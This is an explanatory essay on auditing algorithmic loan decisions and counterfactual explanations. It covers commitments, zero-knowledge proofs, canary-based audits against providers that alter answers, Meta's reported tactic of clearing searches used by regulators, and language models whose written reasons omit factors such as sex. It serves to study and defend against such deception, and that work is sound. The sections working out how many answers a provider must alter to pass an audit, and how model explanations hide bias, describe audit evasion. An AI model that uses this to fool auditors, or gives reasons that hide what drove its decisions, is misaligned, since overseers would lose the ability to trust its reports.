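An expert with legal power to inspect the lender can open the commitment, read the formula and replay the whole log. The expert can also follow a live application from the form to the decision letter, which might reveal a separate program that adds six points after the committed model has run. A commitment to the model alone would not expose that program.

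The expert still has to run the system, for the reason Kleinberg and colleagues gave about reading code. Kroll and colleagues add that with machine learning, the code may show only how the system learned from data, not the rule it learned.

Inspection takes skilled people a long time and exposes trade secrets to them. It covers only the days of the visit and what the provider hands over, and everyone else has to trust the experts' report of the result. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways in which cooperation with outsiders has failed. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation on the platform. In other cases, companies delayed promised data or supplied data with errors that undermined published work. All of this can happen without bad faith, and a commitment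 would have revealed the change of algorithm.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, where a program runs and the computer's owner cannot alter it unnoticed. The chip can sign a statement that lists the program's identifying hash, the input and the output. If Ana's letter included a signed statement like this and the hash matched the lender's public register, she would know that the registered program had refused her file. She could check this without an expert and without the lender revealing its formula.

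Godinot and colleagues object that relying on the chip's signature requires trust in the manufacturer and that physical constraints on deployment limit regulators' use of the approach. The chip also cannot check whether its input is true. If the lender enters the wrong income for Ben, the chip will still sign the calculation as correct.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does the same job with mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The provider proves that a statement about its secret model is true, and whoever checks the proof learns nothing else about the model. For Ana's letter the statement could be:

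c is a commitment to a model M, where M(28, 3, female) = refuse and M(34, 3, female) = approve.

A provider can always produce a passing proof for a true statement, but has only a negligible chance of producing one for a false statement. The checker cannot extract the formula from the proof.

Such a proof would settle the claim test for Ana without giving her access to the system. It wouldn't show her how the model treats men, because a proof covers only the statement that the provider chose to prove or had to prove. A regulator could demand proof of a second statement, about M(28, 3, male). The lender would then have to prove that its committed model approves this man, decline to answer, or have already committed to a model that rejects him.

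A lender committed to the second formula could still supply a valid proof with every refusal, because that formula never gives a higher score than the real one and so refuses everyone the real one refuses. The lender would lack a valid proof only for approved men like Ben, who are unlikely to ask for one. Lenders therefore have to provide proofs for approvals too, and somebody other than the customer has to check those proofs. The same applies to signatures from trusted hardware.

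### Proofs for explanations in 2025 and 2026

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) is, as far as its designers know, the first system that proves an explanation in this way. It combines a commitment to the model with zero-knowledge proofs for LIME, an explanation method that is not counterfactual. LIME samples artificial cases around the recipient's file, runs the model on each one, and fits a simple weighted sum to the decisions, giving the weights as the explanation.

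The provider has to prove that it carried out each of these steps with the committed model. It commits to a random number in advance, and the customer sends another with the query. The sum of the two determines the samples, so neither side can pick them. The same method would stop a provider from trying many seeds for a counterfactual search. For the step that fits the weights, the provider proves only that no other weights could do noticeably better, which takes less work than proving every calculation.

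Yadav and colleagues measured the resources required on three data sets about income and credit, using a server with 64 processors. The table gives their results for neural networks. BorderLIME is a variant of LIME that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision, then samples around that case.

| Cost per explanation | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
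| Checking the proof | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

These delays would be tolerable for loans, since applicants don't expect a letter within seconds. However, the networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had only five or six trees. The software also had to round the networks' weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. A lender would have to make its decisions with the rounded model too, because otherwise the proof would cover a different model from the one that decided.

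BorderLIME comes closest to a counterfactual. It starts from the recipient's file and takes small steps in several random directions until the decision changes, then keeps the nearest case it found. The proof covers this search. But the recipient receives weights rather than that case, and a nearer case may lie in a direction the search didn't try.

No zero-knowledge proof designed for counterfactual explanations seems to have been published by October 2026, but recent work covers related problems. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives provable bounds on the weights that the SHAP method assigns to inputs. *ZK-Value* (2026) gives zero-knowledge proofs of how much each item of training data is worth to a model. In its experiments, a general-purpose proof system failed to complete a single proof on the smallest data set, which shows why such proofs need special design.

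*Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations for Federated AI* (Berning, Dunning and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography to compute counterfactuals from data divided among several organisations. The method finds the nearest case with a different decision while keeping each organisation's records secret from the others. That secrecy does not protect Ana from a lender that misreports the result.

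Proving that a counterfactual is valid should be easier than what *ExpProof* already does. Its LIME proofs cover the model's decisions on 300 sampled cases, while validity requires only two decisions, one on the original file and one on the changed file. Proving that the stated change is the smallest is harder, because the lender has to rule out every nearer case, as an auditor did in *XAudit*. If only Ana's income can change, in steps of €1,000, there are five nearer cases. If many inputs can take any value, the lender cannot check the nearer cases one by one. Yadav and colleagues mention existing methods for proving that a network's decision stays the same within a given distance of a case, which could supply part of the proof.

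### The searches Meta cleaned up

A proof or a log has to be part of the provider's system, and most providers have neither. Their auditors still depend on answers to queries, and a provider that knows the queries can prepare for them. Godinot and colleagues illustrate this with Meta's Ad Library, a public, searchable database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, first published in December 2025, draws on internal company documents. In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about scam advertisements, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Meta realised that the regulators were using its ad library as a simple test of how well it dealt with scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often searched for to find such advertisements,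 then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what looked fraudulent. According to one memo, they found fewer than 100 scam advertisements in one week, and none in the last four days of that week.

Documents described the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not introduce the requirement, and Meta added the tactic to a playbook for other markets, including the United States and Europe. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that the tactic was not misleading, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library.

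Stone's reply is correct about the advertisements that Meta deleted, and the library gave regulators and users the same answers. But those searches were misleading as evidence about the rest of the platform, where scams that used other words could remain. A lender would be doing something similar if it learned which files an auditor would submit and changed its formula for those files alone. Every answer would be true and would replay perfectly. Only questions that the lender could not predict would reveal that it treated other files differently.

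### How many altered answers an auditor catches

Godinot and colleagues study a provider that changes some of its answers to an auditor and leaves its real system alone. The auditor compares approval rates in two groups, such as men and women. Let d be the difference between the two rates and ε the largest difference the auditor will accept. If the smaller group contains n_min people, the provider has to change at least

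(|d| − ε) × n_min

answers to pass. With 200 men and 200 women, hiding an excess of one percentage point takes two changes.

To catch this, the auditor includes some cases for which the real decision is already known, which Godinot and colleagues call canaries. Ben's file is an example, since he has his approval letter. Suppose the audit contains n cases and the provider alters m of the answers. A canary picked at random is among the altered ones with probability m/n. But the provider may recognise it and answer truthfully, so let q be the probability that it doesn't. One canary then exposes the provider with probability qm/n, all k canaries miss with probability (1 − qm/n)ᵏ, and the chance of detection is

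1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

With 400 cases and 20 canaries, none of which the provider recognises, the auditor has about a 9.5 percent chance of catching a provider that alters two answers and about an 88 percent chance of catching one that alters forty. If the provider recognises every canary, q is zero and the auditor catches nothing.

If the provider has altered only a few answers, the auditor needs many canaries to detect it. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of two altered answers among 400, the auditor would need to know the real decision in 311 of the cases. Real decisions are also hard to obtain. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting them from the provider's public service or from crowdworkers, but crowdworkers can say only what the right answer would be, so an honest provider whose model made a mistake would look dishonest.

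### Hiding the real questions in a larger set

The protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in August 2026 is meant to force the provider to alter more answers. The provider and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider decides all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a short digest, which works like a commitment and stops the provider from changing the table later. The auditor then picks a random sample of cases and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.

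The last step uses private information retrieval. The auditor makes a list with a 1 in the position of the answer they want and a 0 everywhere else, then encrypts it. The provider multiplies its table by the encrypted list, which it cannot read. When the auditor decrypts the product, they get only the answer they wanted, because the zeros cancel all the others.

Retrieval is fast. Retrieving an answer from a 128 KiB table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took 1.09 milliseconds and 8.2 KiB of data. Retrieving one from an 8 GiB table took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. These figures exclude preparation, when the provider has to decide every candidate case.

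The provider no longer knows the sample, so it has to make the whole candidate set look fair. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample can look worse than the set it came from. Let N_min be the size of the smaller group in the candidate set, d_C the real difference between the groups there, and δ the risk of failing that the provider accepts. The theorem states that the provider will pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes

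(|d_C| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, rounded up. The square root is the safety margin, and n_min is still the size of the smaller group in the sample.

Godinot and colleagues tested the protocol by calculating how many answers a provider would alter to hide half of its unfairness, assuming the provider recognised a fifth of the canaries. The table shows three of their seven settings, each with 50 canaries.

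| Data and groups | Altered, sample known | Altered, sample hidden | Detected, known | Detected, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the sample appears to almost double the chance of detection in the last two settings. However, the theorem gives a number of changes that is sufficient for the provider, and fewer might be enough. The safety margin is also very large. It is 0.21 for a sample of 400 with equal groups and a 5 percent risk of failing, so a provider facing a tolerance of 0.1 would have to bring the difference below zero. In such cases, Godinot and colleagues assume that the provider removes the whole difference instead. They say this affects some of their settings, but by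 their formula it affects all seven. The chance of detection therefore almost doubles because the comparison is between a provider that hides half of its unfairness and one that hides all of it.

A provider that accepted an even chance of failing could alter fewer answers. In the COMPAS setting, altering about 78 of 2,778 answers would bring the difference in the candidate set down to exactly the tolerance. That is the same share as 39 of 1,389, so the canaries would catch it equally often. Hiding the sample still helps the auditor, though less than the table suggests, because a provider that knows the sample is certain to pass with its 39 changes, while one that doesn't must risk failing or alter more answers. The hate-speech results also show how little canaries achieve when one group is small, since the smaller group there made up 8 percent of the candidates.

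Godinot and colleagues measure approval rates, but an auditor could retrieve answers for claim and omission tests in the same way. The lender's form allows only 8,282 possible files, so all of them could be candidates. To hide the six points completely, the lender would have to alter at least one answer for each of the 114 combinations at which sex changes the decision. If it altered only 114 answers, twenty randomly chosen canaries would catch it about 24 percent of the time. Well-chosen canaries, such as Ana's and Ben's files, do far better, because the answers for those two files must match if sex is to look irrelevant, and one of them would then contradict a letter the lender has already sent.

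The digest commits the provider to a table of answers rather than to a model, and only the canaries connect that table to real decisions. The provider also sees every candidate case. Godinot and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the committed model processes encrypted questions without a shared list, but computing on encrypted data is still slow and often requires changes to the model.

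### When the deciding model is itself the problem

Research in 2021 showed that a provider can build a model whose counterfactuals seem to treat groups equally in an audit, even though the model gives some groups a much easier route to approval. None of the safeguards described so far would prevent this, because the tested model is the one that decides. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that *ExpProof* cannot stop a provider from training a model to produce innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions.

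They recommend a zero-knowledge proof of training, which would show that the provider produced the model from stated data by a stated method. One such project, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, covered only logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, and its researchers called it a first step. In 2025, Yadav and colleagues cited a version for deep neural networks. Even with a proof of training, somebody must still judge whether the stated method is acceptable.

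An auditor can also rely less on any single run of the counterfactual search. Many searches start from the recipient's file, improve it step by step and stop at the first case that gets the other decision, so their result can depend heavily on where they start. If Ana's income were €28,100 instead of €28,000, the rise she needs should fall by €100. A fall of several thousand would suggest that one of the two runs had missed a nearer case. The auditor can repeat the search from many starting points and from slightly altered files, and keep the smallest change that works for the original file. Comparing these smallest changes across groups is safer than comparing the results of single runs.

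An exhaustive search avoids the problem because its result doesn't depend on a starting point. The method of Ignatiev and colleagues, described earlier, searches this way. It may be too slow for models larger than theirs, and an auditor who relies on repeated searches instead can miss a nearer case, however many searches they run.

When one input matters most, the simplest check is to query the model directly. To find out whether women need more income than men, an auditor can submit Bea's file and a man's at every income on the form, which takes 202 queries. Repeatedly halving the range, as before, takes fewer queries, but it assumes that an applicant who qualifies at one income also qualifies at every higher one. A model built to mislead might not behave that way, so an auditor with enough queries should test every income.

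## What a true counterfactual leaves out

Suppose Ana's letter passes every check described so far. The lender ran the model it had committed to, followed a selection rule it had fixed in advance, and found a valid counterfactual. "With €6,000 more income you would have got the loan" is then true and fairly chosen. It can still serve as an excuse, because Ana may conclude from it that the rule is fair, that a better-paid job will get her the loan, or that she is responsible for being refused.

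### Permitted inputs that stand in for protected ones

Suppose the lender drops sex from its formula and instead gives six points to anyone with a postcode in the north of the city. Among its applicants, 80 percent of the ethnic majority live there, but only 20 percent of a minority do. The formula ignores ethnicity, so if an auditor changes the ethnicity recorded in any file and leaves the postcode alone, the decision stays the same and the file passes the omission test.

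The six points change the outcome for applicants whose income and tenure are worth at least 34 points but less than 40. If the same shares of each group live in the north within that range, the lender approves 80 percent of majority applicants in that range and 20 percent of minority applicants. To discover this, the auditor has to test postcode and then use information from outside the model to find out who lives where. The lender may reply that postcode predicts repayment, but querying the model cannot settle whether that is a good enough reason to use it.

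*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses a real dispute of this kind. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs whose employers screened applicants with personality tests. A counterfactual stating that a better test score would have got him an interview would help his complaint, but he would also have to show that his illness had lowered the score and was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support his claim that the illness was irrelevant. Another applicant could receive the same counterfactual but have no such reports.

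Discrimination can also depend on a combination of attributes. Suppose a formula gives three points for being white and three for being a man, and a black woman is five points short. She would still be refused if only her race or only her sex were changed, but a white man with an otherwise identical file would be approved. Huang and Grote point out that ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking every combination of attributes.

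### Can anyone change race or sex like an input?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object to treating race or sex as something one can change while the rest of the person stays the same. They compare three accounts of race. Essentialists take it to be a set of inherited physical traits. Sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists hold that history and political power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary such a category separately from that history. Only the essentialist account fits easily with changing race alone, and they consider that account scientifically outdated.

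They also ask which alternative person the counterfactual describes. In one of their examples, a lender refuses a loan to Nora, a Latina applicant. To judge whether she would have got the loan if she had not been Latina, somebody has to decide what else about her stays the same. If the lender uses postcodes, her ethnicity may make no difference when her postcode is held fixed, but a large difference when she might have lived elsewhere.

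Kusner and colleagues deal with this in their fairness test by drawing a causal model, a diagram of which facts about a person affect which others. They change the person's ethnicity in the diagram, recompute everything that depends on it, and keep the rest fixed. If the diagram has an arrow from ethnicity to postcode, the test can detect the lender's six points for the north. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask how the modeller knows which facts affect which. A modeller who left out the arrow to postcode would clear the same lender.

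Kusner and colleagues also argue that race can be a cause because an experimenter can change how others perceive it, for instance by using a different name on an application. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people don't agree on what they perceive as race either, so the experimenter still has to choose an account of race and defend it.

A simpler defence applies when the software has an explicit entry for sex. If changing that entry on Ana's file turns the refusal into an approval, the system treated "female" as worse than "male", and the auditor needs no theory of what sex is to show this. The objection has more force when the decision stays the same and the lender claims that sex or ethnicity therefore played no part, because the auditor has shown only that one entry made no difference while the others stayed fixed.

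Huang and Grote defend a limited use of such counterfactuals. They distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and argue that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough to trigger a review. They think the applicant may rely on it even if a smaller change, such as an extra year of experience, would also have led to an interview. Kasirzadeh and Smart want designers to state what they take a category to be, whom they consulted about it and what they hold fixed. For the lender that uses postcodes, the most useful disclosure would be what the designers hold fixed.

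### Changing an input and changing a life

Ana would be back at 34 points if she earned the extra €6,000 by changing employers. Barocas and colleagues describe this problem and add that an applicant may not even know that length of employment counts. A letter that mentions only income gives her no reason to avoid changing jobs. The lender could have warned her by adding "provided you stay with your employer".

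Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that counterfactual explanations tell people where they need to get to but not how to get there. They propose searching for the smallest set of actions that would lead to a different decision, once the consequences of those actions are included. In outline, the search solves

min cost(a), subject to f(x(a)) = approve

Here a is an action, x(a) is the applicant's file after that action, and f is the model's decision. An ordinary counterfactual search changes entries in the file directly. This approach, called causal recourse, starts with a change in the applicant's life and works out what the file would then contain.

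*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that does this in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Suppose Ana's employer adds €1,000 to her salary for each year of service. Her income in thousands of euros is then u + years, where u is everything else that affects her pay.

- Abduction works out u from her present file. Since 28 = u + 3, u is 25.
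- Action sets her years in the job to 5.
- Prediction recomputes her income, which is now 25 + 5 = 30.

Her new score is 30 + 10 = 40, so two more years are enough. The ordinary counterfactual gives three years because it holds her income at €28,000. For a new job, the causal answer is much worse than the one in her letter, because she would have no years of service and would need to earn €40,000, which is €12,000 more than she earns now.

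The lender would need to know how Ana's employer sets pay, and it probably doesn't. The same survey notes that a full causal model is often unavailable and that nobody can guarantee recourse without one. A weaker method uses only the causal diagram, not the equations, to find actions that will probably succeed. The lender could then tell Ana that waiting two years is likely to be enough. This is less reassuring than a promise but more honest, because the promise would depend on a guess about her salary.

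Changing a feature in the right direction doesn't guarantee approval either. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. An applicant refused after one year could follow the advice to stay longer, wait too long, and be refused again.

### When the lender replaces the model

Suppose Ana waits the two years and reaches 40 points, but the lender has meanwhile raised its threshold to 44. The lender refuses her again, although its letter was accurate when she received it. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models, for instance after a recession. Explanations can also make retraining necessary if many borrowers change their behaviour to match them and the old patterns in the data no longer hold.

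Wachter and colleagues propose that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise. If Ana makes the stated change, the lender must give her the loan, even if she would not qualify under its new model. This would protect people who spend years following the advice, but someone would have to decide exactly what the lender had promised. If Ana raised her income by changing jobs, she could claim the loan under a promise that covered only the rise in income, but not under one that required everything else on her file to stay the same.

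A binding promise would also give the lender a reason to be cautious. To limit how many applicants could enforce the promise, the lender might tell Ana that €9,000 more would have been enough, which is true and passes the claim test, even if less would have done. The law would therefore have to require the lender to state the smallest sufficient change, and probably set an expiry date so that lenders do not have to honour decade-old standards.

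### Counterfactuals with no real case behind them

A model produces a decision for every possible file, including files unlike any in its training data, and some of those decisions are accidental. Suppose the lender switches to a more complicated model that approves women with three years in their job and an income between €28,500 and €29,500, but refuses those who earn slightly more or less. The nearest counterfactual for Ana is €500 more income, and a claim test confirms it. But if she gets a raise of €2,000, the model refuses her.

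Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such counterfactuals unjustified. They use the word in a technical sense that concerns the training data and has nothing to do with whether a decision is right. A counterfactual e is justified if the training data contain a case a such that

- the model classifies a correctly and gives it the same decision as e;
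- a continuous path leads from e to a without the decision changing anywhere along it.

A computer cannot check every point on a path, so in practice it searches for a chain of cases from e to a. Each case must lie within a small distance ε of the next, and all must receive the same decision.

Their test, called Local Risk Assessment, first finds the nearest correctly classified training case with the opposite decision. For Ana, this would be the most similar past customer whom the model rightly approves. Her distance from that customer sets the search radius. The test then draws many random files within that radius, runs the model on each, and groups the approved ones into clusters by linking files that lie within ε of each other. The cluster containing the real customer counts as justified.

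Other clusters may still connect to customers farther away. The test therefore widens the search to the next nearest approved customer, draws more files, and repeats. A cluster is unjustified if it stops growing before it reaches a real case, or if the test runs out of customers. With n_J justified and n_U unjustified counterfactuals among the files first drawn, the local risk is

n_U / (n_U + n_J)

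In a simple illustration, Laugel and colleagues trained a model made of three decision trees on artificial data. It classified about 98 percent of the test cases correctly, yet it had a region of unjustified counterfactuals close to the case they were explaining. They report that the risk of unjustified counterfactuals was also high on several other data sets, and that most leading search methods did not distinguish them from justified ones.

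The test requires the training data, which an outside auditor often lacks. Its result also depends on the settings. It can miss a small pocket if it uses too few random files, and if ε is too large, it can link a pocket to real customers across a gap of refused files. Laugel and colleagues designed it for data with few inputs, where random files can cover the neighbourhood reasonably well.

An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model. Ana would learn from it that a quirk of the software affects her chances, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would consider that a merit. They argue that when the aim is to understand a model, even physically impossible counterfactuals are legitimate if the model allows them. The lender misleads Ana only if it presents the quirk as something it learned from its lending experience.

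Passing the test is no evidence of fairness either. If the training data include a man with €28,000 and three years in his job who repaid his loan, the counterfactual "if you had been a man" describes a file identical to his, so it has the best possible support in the data.

### Advice in place of a reason

The letter about income takes the lender's rule as given and tells Ana what she would have to change. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh illustrate the danger of this with a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the landlord used flammable materials, against safety regulations. The landlord could tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had installed several fountain walls instead of keeping furniture and books along the walls. That may be true, and the tenants could do it in their next flat, but it would still be absurd because it answers a question about the landlord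 with advice for the tenants.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the responsibility sometimes belongs to the applicant. If the lender's rule is fair and Ana earns too little, advice about her income does not deflect responsibility. But they object that recourse assumes the system is fair, robust and trustworthy, while the applicant often has no way to know whether it is.

They compare explanation hacking to p-hacking in the social sciences, where a researcher tries different variables or stopping points until a result looks statistically significant. People can do either without bad intent. A provider that tailors every explanation to what applicants find acceptable or easy to act on discards the counterfactuals that would make applicants question the system.

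Counterfactual advice can also distract from an ordinary mistake in the data. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the counterfactual gave the ratio she needed, she could calculate that she already meets it and would notice the error. A counterfactual about some other input would be true of the faulty record but would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote recommend a simpler remedy, which is to show applicants the data on file and ask whether it is correct.

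In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and it would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. The data are correct, and the pattern is sensible because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron. The counterfactual is accurate about what the model would predict, and if Yaojun knows enough medicine, he can use it as a clue that the prediction is wrong for him.

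### Understanding before recourse

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that providers should put understanding before recourse. They distinguish the core reasons for an event from peripheral ones. An apple falls because it has ripened and the Earth's gravity pulls it down. The Moon also pulls on it slightly, but nobody needs to know that to understand the fall. The bank refused the 65-year-old mainly because of age, so they would require its explanation to mention age. The bank could add advice about debt and income, but should call it a recommendation.

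They acknowledge that they have not worked out how to find the core reasons. One suggestion is to combine counterfactuals from many people and look for the inputs that matter across them. At Ana's lender, this would identify income and tenure as the core reasons. Sex changes so few of the lender's possible decisions that the method could easily classify it as peripheral. Ana would then understand the lender's general rule quite well but miss the fact that matters most to her complaint.

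Huang and Grote make the same objection in general terms. An applicant who would have been accepted had only their race been different should be able to contest the rejection, even if race was not the primary reason for it. They therefore treat contesting a past decision as a separate purpose from recourse, which concerns the next application. A provider cannot expect one counterfactual to serve both purposes, since recourse has to involve things people can change, which often excludes the things they complain about.

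Their solution is to let recipients ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a caseworker. Ana could ask directly whether a man with her file would have got the loan, and the lender could not steer her towards income. The number is limited because enough answers would let somebody reconstruct the model or infer private data. Recipients get help because they may not know what to ask. Behm, for instance, knew about his disorder but may not have realised that it affected his test score.

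### Justifying the whole system

Ana could understand the lender's rule completely and still want to know why anyone should accept it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that governments in particular owe the public a justification of the whole system. That justification should cover what the system is meant to achieve, how well its builders trained it for that purpose, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. Counterfactuals leave all of this out and suggest that something about the individual caused the unfavourable decision.

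Pamuk's clearest example is the algorithm that the British government used to assign A-level grades when the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. The algorithm combined each school's past results with the school's ranking of its pupils, without using machine learning. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. A true counterfactual for such a student would have been that a higher place in the ranking would have meant a better grade. Giving that explanation would have meant urging the people the system treated most unfairly to work harder.

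The public could judge the system because the government had said its aims were to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages, and because there was evidence of which schools lost out. Protests followed, and two senior officials left their posts. Pamuk adds that justifications have this effect only where people are paying attention and can sanction officials.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that what matters to people is a right to justification, not a right to explanation. They point out that an appeal judge assesses the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and usually does not ask what really moved the trial judge. They argue that a reliable and justifiable model can likewise deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.

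They imagine a queue for organ transplants in which 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, come before 50 black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Tom, who is black, is in position 57. Telling him which inputs put him there would not make the queue acceptable. Only an argument about need, likely benefit and equal treatment could justify it, and such an argument is hard to find here.

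This argument is persuasive about what makes a system acceptable, but it offers little protection against fabrication. The lender could give excellent reasons for judging applicants by income and tenure while its formula also gives six points to men. Its reasons would be sound, but they would mislead people about what it does. Babic and colleagues' own comparison has an exception of this kind, because an appeal court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. To find the equivalent of a bribe in the lender's system, somebody has to establish what its decisions depend on. A justification of the system therefore needs the claim and omission tests as well.

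### What recourse is still worth

Advice can still be useful. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people can plan their lives only if they know how to reverse decisions that upset their plans. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh set out this defence of recourse before criticising it. A refused loan may force Ana to postpone a move or a course of study. If she needs the money more than a ruling on the lender's conduct, reliable advice on how to get it is valuable to her, even if the lender's rule is unfair.

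Pamuk grants that correct counterfactuals give people more power to get what they want, but argues that they also give the provider power over those people. Suppose a child protection system told parents that they could keep their child if they moved house or began psychiatric treatment. They would have little choice but to comply, even though they could not examine the basis for the advice. This worry is weaker when the stakes are smaller and people have more alternatives, as Ana does because she can go to another lender.

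Whether Ana should wait two years to satisfy this lender depends on information that recourse leaves out. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that understanding a decision also helps people plan, because they learn which options are closed to them. If Ana learns that a man with her file would have got the loan, she may decide to apply elsewhere tomorrow instead of waiting, in which case the fuller explanation would also be the better advice.

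### When a person makes the final decision

In many organisations a model only recommends, and an employee decides. Huang and Grote set this case aside because they think it needs its own paper, but they note that it complicates complaints, because an employee can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one.

Suppose the lender's formula recommends approval or rejection, and a loan officer makes the final decision. An auditor can test the claim "With €6,000 more income, the system would have recommended approval." But "With €6,000 more income, you would have got the loan" is also a prediction about the officer. If past records show that officers accept 95 percent of such recommendations, the lender can say that Ana would probably have got the loan, but running the model cannot justify a stronger claim.

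An employee's discretion can also hide discrimination. If the lender removed the six points for men from its formula, its officers could still approve men who score at least 34 and refuse women who score less than 40. The decisions would be the same as before, but the omission test on the model would show that sex makes no difference, and the counterfactual about Ana's income would be true of the recommendation. To detect the discrimination, an auditor would need both the recommendation and the final decision for each applicant. Ben's file, for example, would show that the model scored him 34 and recommended refusal, but an officer approved his loan.

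The opposite may have happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a risk score along with their own judgment to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Pamuk cites research that found racial disparities in the algorithm's predictions, which the screeners reduced because they mistrusted its recommendations. Other studies of the same system found no significant racial bias. But if the research Pamuk cites is right, counterfactuals from the model alone would have made the county's decisions look more discriminatory than they were.

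An honest letter would therefore state what the model recommended and, separately, why the officer followed or overruled it. An auditor could check the first statement by running the model. To check the second, the auditor would have to compare the officer's decisions across many similar files.

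## When a language model writes the reasons

A lender could also give the loan officer's job to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. The model can read a whole application, including letters and free-text answers, approve or refuse it, and write a fluent reason. An auditor with access can rerun the model, which is impossible with a loan officer's decision, and compare its reasons with its decisions.

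Suppose Ana's lender has a language model write the reasons for its decisions. The model writes that Ana's loan was refused because her income is modest and three years is a short time in a job. For Ben, it writes that three years of steady work outweigh a modest income. Both reasons cite true facts, but a reader can't tell from them whether sex made the difference.

### Why the reason can leave out what mattered

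A language model generates its decision and its reason in the same way, by repeatedly adding a piece of text that is likely to follow what is already there. If the decision comes first, the reason only has to fit it, and many loan files contain facts that would fit either decision. If the reason comes first, it can influence the decision, but it may leave out other things that also do, as Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. For example, the word "female" stays in the input while the model writes, so it can affect how the reason describes three years in a job without being mentioned.

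A reason in counterfactual form has the same weakness. The counterfactuals in earlier sections came from running the deciding model on changed inputs. When a language model writes "with €6,000 more income, this application would have succeeded", the sentence may be plausible even if nobody has run the deciding model with the higher income.

Researchers use counterfactuals in two ways to test whether a written reason is faithful to the model's behaviour. They can edit the input themselves, see whether the decision changes, and compare the result with the reason. They can also ask the model what would have changed its answer, then make that change and see whether the answer changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical uses of language models, warns against combining the two tests into a single score, because a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

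### Editing a file and running it many times

To find out whether sex affected Ana's refusal, the auditor holds the model version, instructions and settings constant and makes a copy of her file that differs only in sex. In free text, that means changing her first name, pronouns and any title. This omission test requires running each version of the file more than once, because language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and the same file can be refused in one run and approved in the next.

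The auditor therefore runs each copy many times and compares the approval rates. Suppose the model approves the female copy in 40 of 100 runs and the male copy in 60. The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100)

or about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only ten runs of each copy, the standard error would be about 22 points, and the same difference would mean very little.

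Finally, the auditor reads the 200 reasons and counts how many cite sex. If none do, the reasons omit a factor that changed the chance of approval. A claim test needs the same repeated runs.

Randomness also weakens the claims a counterfactual can support. Under the lender's formula, a man with Ana's file would definitely have got the loan. With a language model, the auditor can show only that his chance would have been about 60 percent, compared with Ana's 40 percent, so the model might have refused him too.

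### Influences the reasons never mention

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, were among the first to document the problem. They asked models which of two people fit a description when the facts did not settle it, and added weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying. According to Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) in *Walk the Talk?*, the models could use this evidence to rationalise a biased choice, and their explanations masked the bias.

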